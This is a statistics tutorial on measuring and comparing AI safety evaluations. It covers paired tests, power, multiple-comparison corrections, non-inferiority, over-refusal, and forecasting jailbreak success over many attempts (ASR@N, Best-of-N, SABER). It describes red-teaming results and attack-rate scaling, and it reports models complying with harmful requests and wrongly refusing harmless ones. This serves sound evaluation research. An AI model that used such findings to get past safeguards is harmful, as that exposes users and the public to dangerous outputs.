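In the example, the standard error of the difference is 0.99 points, while the two models' standard errors add up to 1.35. Textbook 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times that sum, or 2.65 points, but a gap of 1.94 points is already significant at the 5% level. If the two standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.) Separate intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but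 if they overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

Some prompts are harder than others for every model. If A and B answer the same list, that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Miller subtracts the two scores on each prompt and computes the standard error from the differences $d_i$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

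In the example, $d_i$ is 1 on the 10 prompts where only A failed, −1 on the 2 where only B failed, and 0 on the other 388. The paired standard error is 0.86 points, compared with 0.99 without pairing. The two models' labels have a correlation of only 0.28, and a higher correlation would reduce the standard error more. If the tester has several answers per prompt, $d_i$ is the difference between the two models' averages for that prompt.

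McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models got different labels. If the models were equally likely to fail, each of these 12 prompts would be a coin toss between "only A" and "only B". The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{79}{4096} \approx 0.039$$

Fisher's exact test, the usual unpaired counterpart, gives a p-value of 0.074 for the same rates. The paired result depends on how many prompts both models failed on. If A had failed on all four prompts that B failed on, the disagreements would split 8 to 0 and the p-value would be 0.008. If A had failed on none of them, the split would be 12 to 4 and the p-value 0.077. Two published rates are therefore not enough for a paired test, and a report should also give the number of prompts that only A failed on and the number that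 only B failed on.

The counts also give an odds ratio of 10/2 = 5, which compares A's odds with B's on the same prompt, whereas the odds ratio of 3.06 compares their average rates. A mixed model with an effect for each prompt also estimates a same-prompt odds ratio, so a report should state which kind of odds ratio it gives.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and found the exact one overly conservative. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.022 here. With fewer than six disagreements, the exact test can't reach 0.05, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.0625. It will therefore nearly always show no significant difference between two models that almost never produce harm.

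A p-value doesn't tell anyone how large the gap is. Tango's interval does for a paired difference what Wilson's does for a single rate: it keeps every candidate difference $\theta$ that the data don't contradict. With $b$ prompts where only A failed and $c$ where only B failed, the limits are the values of $\theta$ that solve

$$\frac{b - c - n\theta}{\sqrt{n\,\big(2\tilde p + \theta(1-\theta)\big)}} = \pm 1.96$$

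where $\tilde p$ is the most likely share of "only B" prompts if the true difference is $\theta$. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the closed formula for $\tilde p$. For the example:

| Method | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, bell curve | 0.1 to 3.9 points | 0.043 |
| Unpaired, Fisher's exact test | none | 0.074 |
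| Paired, Miller's standard error | 0.3 to 3.7 points | 0.020 |
| Paired, Tango's interval and its test | 0.4 to 4.1 points | 0.021 |
| Paired, exact McNemar test | none | 0.039 |

The paired test gives a p-value roughly half that of an unpaired test of the same kind. The gap could still be as small as a fraction of a percentage point or as large as four points, and an approximate paired interval for the rate ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.0.

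All of these methods assume that the prompts are independent. If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates, Miller's clustered version of the paired formula adds up the differences within each template before squaring. Suppose the ten prompts that only A failed came from two templates, five from each, and the two that only B failed came from a third template. The standard error then rises to 1.81 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5, leaving little evidence that A is worse.

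These tests also cannot correct for a judge that makes more errors on one model's outputs than on the other's. Such errors can produce a statistically significant gap between two equally safe models.

### How much a model differs from itself

Some language models pass each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks, known as experts, and operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts. *SafeStart* applies most of the tools above to test whether that change weakens refusals. The study sent 472 requests to each original model and its faster version, both as written and in two altered wordings meant to get past refusals. It used an exact McNemar test for each of the 21 main comparisons (seven models in three wordings) and Tango's method for the intervals.

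With about two thirds of the experts, the attack success rate under one altered wording rose significantly on three models, by 6.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 9.5 for OLMoE and 18.4 for Qwen1.5-MoE. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 responses turned from safe to harmful, and the net rise of 87 implies that 14 turned from harmful to safe. Two other models became safer under the same wording.

The researchers also reran each original model four times with the prompts in a different order. Although every model always generated the most likely next word, up to 12.5% of the labels changed. Most changes cancelled out, and the net change did not exceed 2.75 percentage points in any of the 84 comparisons with the first run. Four comparisons had p-values below 0.05, about as many as the 4.2 expected by chance.

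The last result is mildly reassuring about McNemar's test. Random label changes are equally likely in either direction, so the test already allows for them. The check is weak because the exact test should produce fewer than 5% false positives and the four reruns of a model share one reference run. Two of the four low p-values came from the same model and wording.

If $d$ labels change at random among $n$ prompts, the net change in the rate has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d}/n$. Two runs of the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite differed on 36 labels, so the standard deviation is 6/472, or 1.3 points. On a test of that size, a two-point gap between two models is no larger than the gap often seen between two runs of the same model. The noise is smaller when a model refuses nearly everything, since fewer prompts are close calls. In the running example, the two models disagree on only 12 labels,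 so the standard deviation is 0.9 points and a gap of 2.0 points is larger relative to the noise.

A single reference run can skew every comparison that uses it. *SafeStart* later added DeepSeek-MoE-16B, whose four reruns under the same altered wording came out 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than its first run. The faster version looked 0.6 points safer than that first run but 1.2 points less safe than the average of all five runs. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the change of sign is a good reason to rerun the baseline before announcing a small improvement.

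A model's behaviour can also change while its rate stays the same. On plain requests, the faster Qwen1.5-MoE had the same attack success rate as the original but differed from it on 28 labels, compared with 9 for a rerun. That excess is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the noise comes from the judge. In Larsen's study, 81 labels changed for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero, and at least 9 of them changed because of the judge alone.

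### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two independent samples, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between true rates of 3% and 1% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level takes about 765 prompts per model. With 400 prompts per model, the power is about 53%, so nearly half of such evaluations would find no significant difference.

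Miller's version of the formula for paired data replaces the square bracket with the variance of the paired differences. If the two models disagree as often as in the example, it gives about 580 prompts. The formula also shows how much extra answers per question help. In Miller's worked case of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

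Comparing two models with low harm rates requires many prompts. Kaur calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. A power of 80% would require about 4,670 prompts per model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough. These figures depend only on the number of prompts, so they don't measure the suites' quality. Kaur also notes that comparing models is harder than bounding one model's rate. A run of 400 prompts with no harmful outputs bounds a model's rate at 0.75%, but a comparison using 400 prompts per model will usually miss a halving from 1%.

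Significant results from underpowered tests also exaggerate the true gap. With 400 paired prompts and the example's variance, only observed gaps above about 1.7 points reach significance. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result that shows A as worse overstates it.

### Many comparisons at once

Safety evaluations often compare several models on several prompt sets. With 21 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{21}$, or 66%.

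Holm's correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% across a family of tests. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the tester raises it to match, and any value above 1 is set to 1. The tester then compares the adjusted values with 0.05.

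Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, applied this to refusals in several languages. They sent 190 harmful requests to each model in matched versions that differed in which part of the request was in Spanish or Chinese. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek they had planned six tests in advance, and four of them show how the correction works:

| Test | Requests refused in one version only | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted |
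|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Spanish gap minus Chinese gap | not applicable | below 0.001 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 12 and 2 | 0.013 | 5 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 12 and 2 | 0.013 | 4 | 0.065 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 13 and 3 | 0.021 | 3 | 0.065 |

The last two products are 0.052 and 0.064, but Holm's rule raises both to 0.065. Each of these three gaps is about 5.3 points and has an uncorrected 95% interval that excludes zero, but all three narrowly fail the correction. With a second judge's labels, the gaps were almost the same, at 4.8 to 5.9 points, but the two Spanish gaps passed the correction, at 0.017 and 0.025. When a difference crosses the 5% threshold because the judge changed, its size and interval describe it better than the word "significant".

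The outcome also depends on which tests belong to the family. Over all 46 tests that Zhou and colleagues ran on the two models, the adjusted p-values of the individual gaps were 0.41 or higher. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient, since it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With this method, over the same 46 tests, both Spanish gaps were significant at 0.037 and Gemini's Chinese gap narrowly missed significance at 0.0515. Mistral Small 4 refused 28 requests only in one Spanish version and 2 only in the other, a gap of 13.7 percentage points that remained clearly significant after Holm's correction. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the first results, so they call that finding exploratory.

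Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't always remove weak results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) ran 21 McNemar tests comparing refusals with and without access to tools, one for each of seven models on each of three sets of harmful requests. On one set, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 264 requests only without tools and 124 only with them. The weakest result, for Kimi-K2.5, was 236 against 192, with a p-value of 0.038. Applying Holm's method to the published p-values leaves all 21 results significant, because it multiplies the largest p-value by only 1 once the others have passed. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by 21, so that result and one other would no longer be significant.

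When the same prompts appear under more than two conditions, an overall test can come before pairwise comparisons. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, to check whether refusals differed among five cues in the prompt. It ran the test for 24 combinations of model and language, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and applied Holm's correction within each set of 24 tests.

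Another common mistake is to conclude that two models differ because a result is significant for one and not for the other. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek's Spanish gap was significantly larger than its Chinese gap, by 5.8 points, while the two gaps were equal on Gemini. A direct test of whether the models differed, on the 185 requests with complete data for both, gave a difference of 5.9 points with an interval from −0.5 to 12.4 and a p-value of 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level.

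In safety testing, a false alarm is often less serious than a missed increase in harm. Holm's correction guards against false alarms, but the more tests a developer includes, the easier it becomes to report that no increase was significant. A developer who wants to claim that a change did no harm needs a test designed for that claim.

### Showing that a model is no worse

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest increase in the harmful-output rate that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least that much, and the data have to reject it:

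$$H_0: p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} < \Delta$$

The tester checks whether the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the difference is below $\Delta$, which is a one-sided test at the 5% level. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* explains that, for paired labels, Tango's interval and a test by Nam agree because they use the same formula. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends the test to two models scored on the same clustered data.

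If a model and its update each fail on 4 of 400 prompts, with one failure in common, the difference in their failure rates is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1.0. The 90% Tango interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 1.2 percentage points, so the update's rate could still be more than double the old rate of 1%. This result shows non-inferiority with a margin of 1.5 points but not 0.5 points. If disagreements are this rare and there is no true difference, showing non-inferiority at 0.5 points with 80% power would require about 3,700 prompts.

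*SafeStart* tested whether its proposed remedy, which runs all the experts at the start of each response and fewer afterwards, raised the attack success rate by less than 3 points. The researchers fixed the analysis before generating any answers to 889 new requests. Using fewer experts throughout raised the rate by 21.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 on OLMoE. With the remedy, the increases were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The test succeeded on Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE but failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That failure does not prove that the remedy is worse there, because the data are compatible with an increase of more than 3 points and also with a much smaller one.

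A margin can also hide a real increase. On the original 472 requests, *SafeStart* called a change equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay between −3 and 3 points. The change, pooled over the three models and scored by a second judge, was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so it passed the equivalence test even though the interval excludes zero. Three points is a moderate allowance for models that comply with 24% to 47% of such requests. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts, the same margin would allow the rate to quadruple. The tester should therefore consider the old model's rate when choosing the margin, and choose it before seeing the results. *SafeStart* chose its margin after the first two models had already run.

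### Harmful outputs and over-refusal together

A model can produce fewer harmful outputs simply by refusing more prompts. In the hypothetical example, A and B also receive the same 400 harmless prompts. A wrongly refuses 20 and B wrongly refuses 36, including 8 that only A refuses and 24 that only B refuses.

| | A | B | B minus A (95% Tango interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | 3.0% | 1.0% | −2.0 points (−4.1 to −0.4) |
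| Over-refusal rate | 5.0% | 9.0% | +4.0 points (1.3 to 7.0) |

B is better on one measure and worse on the other, and a significance test cannot show which model is preferable. A has the lower average error rate (4% versus 5%), but only because the average gives equal weight to wrongly refused harmless requests and harmful outputs.

The balance depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how much each error costs. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, a harmful output costs $c_H$ and a wrong refusal costs $c_R$, the expected cost per request is

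$$\pi\, c_H\, p_{\text{harm}} + (1-\pi)\, c_R\, p_{\text{over-refusal}}$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, B would prevent 20 harmful outputs per million requests but wrongly refuse about 40,000 more harmless requests. That is 2,000 wrong refusals for each harmful output prevented, which might be worthwhile if the outputs would help someone build weapons but excessive if they are mild insults. The true number of wrong refusals would probably be lower, because over-refusal tests mostly use harmless prompts that look suspicious. Even so, developers who do this calculation have to state a trade-off that a single score would hide.

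Al Hasan and Biswas plot each model's over-refusal against its harmful compliance and mark the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both measures. Among the five models they tabulate, Llama-3-8B wrongly refuses 11.12% of harmless prompts and complies harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B beats it on both, with 0.80% and 0.16%. No model beats Falcon-3-7B on both, with its 9.47% and 0.00%. A model on the frontier can still be unsafe, since DeepSeek-R1-7B is there because it has the lowest over-refusal rate, even though it complies harmfully with almost 30% of toxic prompts. The frontier also doesn't account for sampling error, and a few labels could change whether Falcon or Qwen has less harmful compliance.

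*SafeStart* includes a case where measuring only over-refusal would have hidden a loss of safety. With fewer experts, Qwen1.5-MoE's over-refusal on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, but its attack success rate under the altered wording rose by 18.4 points. In a compressed version of the same model, the attack success rate under that wording fell by 8.5 points and over-refusal fell slightly, from 24.0% to 23.6%, although the model lost some accuracy on general knowledge and maths.

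A developer who claims that an update is safer should show that harmful outputs fell and that over-refusal rose by less than a set margin. Each test can use the full 5% level because the claim requires both to succeed. If the developer would announce a gain on either measure alone, the two tests need a multiple-testing correction such as Holm's.

Safety evaluations often include too few harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues used 190 harmful requests but only 50 harmless ones. On the harmless requests, the differences in refusal rate between matched versions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points across the four models, and none was significant. They conclude that their sample can't show whether the language effects are specific to harmful requests. A developer using the same 50 prompts also could not show that over-refusal had stayed within a few points of its earlier level.

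## Success over many attempts and very rare failures

Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't have to accept the first refusal. They can send the same prompt again, and many studies of attacks allow this. ASR@N counts a prompt as broken if any of $N$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and prompt $i$ has a per-prompt probability $p_i$, the expected value over $n$ prompts is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

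At $N=1$, ASR@$N$ is the ordinary attack success rate, the average of the $p_i$. At larger $N$, it also depends on how the $p_i$ vary across prompts. For example, if the average is 20%, ASR@10 is 89% when every prompt works one time in five, but still 20% when a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do. ASR@1 and ASR@10 are therefore different estimands, and neither can be calculated from the other alone.

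### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set success over many attempts against success over one. Huang and colleagues had tested their own attack, Generation Exploitation, against an established one called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. For Generation Exploitation, they collected eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per prompt, and had a scoring model pick the one to judge. For GCG, they judged one response per prompt. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the reported ASRs don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest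 giving GCG 392 scored attempts as well.

They then measured the effect of repetition alone by sampling 49 responses per prompt. ASR@49 rose with temperature even where the average success rate barely changed, because higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of success on each try, which can make at least one success in 49 tries likely.

A second rerun tested the comparison by Chu and colleagues, who gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per prompt but gave the unaltered prompts only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature and got a score of 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for the unaltered prompts, 0.88 for the best attack on that model and less than 0.6 for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and many of the 160 prompts were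 not clearly harmful. The 0.83 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, but the rerun does show that attacks given 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

The label "Top-1" has two meanings. Chu and colleagues count a prompt as broken if any variant of an attack works on it. The GPTFuzzer paper instead reports the highest success rate that any single variant achieves over all prompts. If two variants each work on a different half of the prompts, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

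### Repeated attempts, repeated judge errors

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any success. With 100 responses, keyword matching counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and a language-model judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. The team also found incoherent text among the apparent successes.

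A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge independently misflags each harmless response with 2% probability, a model that never produces harmful output gets an ASR@100 of $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Testers can't directly use error rates measured on single responses to correct ASR@N, so Nguyen and colleagues advise validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects one response out of many.

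The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna 7B, the DeepInception attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per response, DeepInception would have succeeded on about 85% of requests with five responses, not 66%. Some requests were evidently much harder than others, though the 66% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 requests.

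### When prompts differ in difficulty

A Beta distribution can describe that unevenness. Suppose the per-prompt probabilities follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, which has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A prompt with probability $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$, and ASR@N is one minus the average of this over the distribution:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp$$

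Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The factor $(1-p)^N$ only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$, so the integral is another Beta constant, and the result simplifies to a product:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the chance that a prompt that has survived $j$ attempts survives the next one. For $\text{Beta}(0.4,\,4)$ the factors are 4/4.4, 5/5.4, 6/6.4 and so on. They approach 1 because the prompts still unbroken are increasingly the hard ones. This distribution has a mean of 9.1%, and the table compares it with a set of prompts that all have a 9.1% chance of being broken on each attempt.

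| Attempts per prompt | ASR@N, Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N, every prompt at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |

If every prompt had the same chance of breaking on each attempt, 32 attempts would break 95% of the prompts. If the chances follow the Beta distribution, it takes about 6,600 attempts, because 30% of the prompts have a chance below 1% and 12% have a chance below 0.1%. For any given average chance, ASR@N is highest when all prompts have the same chance. Putting an average rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ therefore overstates the risk of repeated attempts on one prompt when chances differ between prompts.

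The same formula is correct if an attacker draws a new random request from this distribution for each try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 61%, regardless of the distribution's spread. If the attacker instead tries one random request ten times, the chance is 41%. A report should state which of these two probabilities it gives.

For large $N$ the product is close to a power law:

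$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how many prompts have a near-zero chance of being broken on each attempt, and it determines how fast the share of unbroken prompts falls. At $\alpha=0.4$, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to $10^{-0.4}$, or about 40%, of what it was.

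### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) uses this law to forecast ASR over many attempts from measurements over a few. Its method, SABER, has three steps.

1. Make $n$ attempts on each of $K$ prompts and count the successes $k_i$ on each.
2. Find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make these counts most probable. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, each count follows a Beta-binomial distribution, and the quantity to maximize is $\sum_i \log B(k_i+\alpha,\;n-k_i+\beta) - K\log B(\alpha,\beta)$.
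3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with the power law:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the example above, ASR@100 is 73.6%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.264\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 89.5%. The exact value is 89.4%.

The Beta-binomial fit accounts for noise in the observed shares $k_i/n$, so it also works when prompts have different numbers of attempts. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the shares would be simpler, but it would treat them as exact.

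Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts and used only them to forecast it, repeating this five times. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that puts each request's observed success rate, $k_i/n$, into $1-(1-k_i/n)^N$.

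The naive method fails because it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In the $\text{Beta}(0.4,\,4)$ example, 26% of prompts have no successes in 100 attempts, but 60% of those would succeed at least once in the next 900. The naive forecast barely exceeds ASR@100, however large $N$ is.

SABER also explains why rankings of attacks change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, an attack called ADV-LLM succeeds more often on the first try than one called text augmentation. The fitted distributions have means of 27% and 15%. At 15 attempts text augmentation is ahead, and at 1,000 it has broken 93% of the requests against 75%. Its fitted $\alpha$ is 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM, which had many requests it almost never broke. (In one passage Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth, but their own formula implies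 the opposite.)

The average error was 1.66 points, but the largest was 6. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the method tends to make models look safer than they are. Every true ASR@1000 lay between 72% and 100%, which left little room for the forecasts to be wrong, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most strongly protected models. In some cases, the choice of judge changed the result by more than the forecasting error. For text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, the true ASR@1000 was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other.

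The forecasts and the true values were for the same 159 requests. SABER's confidence interval treats ASR@n as known and accounts only for error in $\alpha$, so it applies to that fixed list, not to the population of similar requests. For that population, an ASR@100 of 74% on 159 prompts already has a Wilson interval of about 66% to 80%.

SABER assumes that each prompt has a fixed probability of success, that attempts are independent, and that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues checked the last assumption by comparing the observed counts with simulated ones. Nine of the 12 cases passed, one was marginal and two failed, partly because too many prompts succeeded nearly always or nearly never. A pass is only limited support for the 1,000-attempt forecast, which depends on the distribution of probabilities between about 0.1% and 1%. Most prompts in that range show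 zero or one success in 100 attempts, so the counts reveal little about the distribution's shape there.

A Beta distribution also gives no prompts a success probability of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter blocks a share $\pi$ of prompts on every attempt, the ceiling is $1-\pi$. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes $\pi$, but estimating it requires distinguishing a success probability of zero from one of 1 in 10,000, which takes far more than 100 attempts.

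As with average rates, adding prompts usually helps more than adding attempts per prompt. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts and true values of 0.4 and 4, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. HarmBench has too few requests for that, so it is best to include all of them and make more attempts on each.

### The straight line in Best-of-N results

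Before SABER, Hughes and colleagues studied the same kind of repetition in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They plotted $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ against $N$ on log-log axes, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. They could extend the line to larger $N$, but its slope differed from case to case and they had no theory to predict it.

The power law supplies one. When ASR@N is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is approximately $1-\text{ASR@}N$, so

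$$\log\big(-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\big) \approx \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} - \alpha\log N$$

The slope is $-\alpha$, and the intercept depends on both parameters. The approximation breaks down at low success rates (at an ASR of 10%, $-\ln(\text{ASR})$ is 2.30 and $1-\text{ASR}$ is 0.90), but the line can still look straight. For $\text{Beta}(0.4,\,4)$, the downward slope is 0.43 between 1 and 10 attempts, 0.47 between 10 and 100, and 0.43 between 100 and 1,000, before it settles towards 0.40. A line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts an ASR of 90.1% at 1,000, which is less than one percentage point too high. A good straight-line fit is therefore compatible with the Beta model but doesn't confirm it, and the fitted slope is not exactly $\alpha$.

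### When every repeat must succeed

A tester can also measure the share of prompts on which all $k$ repeats succeed, the opposite of ASR@N. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose this as a measure of how consistent an attack is. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two Llama Guard classifiers as judges. Under their standard settings, requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. The best attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

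Most of this instability came from the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, one verdict and ten verdicts gave identical rates. At 1.0, the rate for ten verdicts was 15 to 54 points lower than at zero, with the largest drop from 86% to 32%. Repeating the attack with different random seeds typically moved the ASR by up to 20 points, and by 50 for one group of combinations. Those figures come from a set of ten prompts, where changing one label moves the rate by 10 points. The order of the attacks stayed the same, so a published ranking may hold even if the percentages behind it change.

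Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR. That doesn't follow from the drop. If a response has probability $p$ of a harmful verdict, one verdict gives an unbiased estimate of the average $p$, while ten unanimous verdicts estimate the average of $p^{10}$, which is lower even when the judge has no overall tendency to flag too much. In the running example, with $p$ as the chance of success per attempt, the rates are

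| Criterion, Beta(0.4, 4) | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 9.1% |
| At least one of ten succeeds | 41% |
| All ten succeed | 0.02% |

As the number of repeats grows, the success rate under the "any" criterion approaches the share of prompts that can ever work, and the rate under the "all" criterion approaches the share that always work. The "any" rate matters for an attacker who needs one answer, and the "all" rate for someone choosing an attack that works reliably. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes disagreement between repeated verdicts, but a borderline response then gets the same questionable label every time. Monteuuis and colleagues are right that a paper should report the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts.

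### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

ASR@N covers many attempts on each prompt. A deployed model also receives a very large number of different prompts, and a test set may contain none of the few that cause unwanted behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to predict the highest probability of unwanted behavior on any single prompt among tens of thousands.

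Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a convenient tail, because the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for a transformed probability, the score

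$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The inner logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities and the outer one compresses them again, so probabilities of 50%, 1% and one in a million have scores of 0.37, −1.53 and −2.63. The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Estimate the per-prompt probability of each test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log(\text{share of prompts above } \psi) = a\psi + b$.
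3. For $n$ prompts in deployment, set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.
4. Turn the score back into a probability, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test prompts puts the top 1% above a score of −2.5 and the top 0.1% above −2.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.0005% and 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in prompts raises the forecast score of the worst prompt by 0.5. The forecast is then −1.5, or 1.1%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1.0, or 6.6%, for the worst of 100,000. The forecast can reach 6.6% even if every test prompt has a probability far below that.

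Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, a method they call log-normal.

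| Forecast of the highest probability | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The tail fit was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so its remaining forecasts must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. More test prompts improved the tail fit but barely improved the log-normal fit, which describes typical prompts well and extreme ones badly. An unbiased method would underestimate risk half of the time. The tail fit tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, while the log-normal fit tends to give false reassurance by underestimating it.

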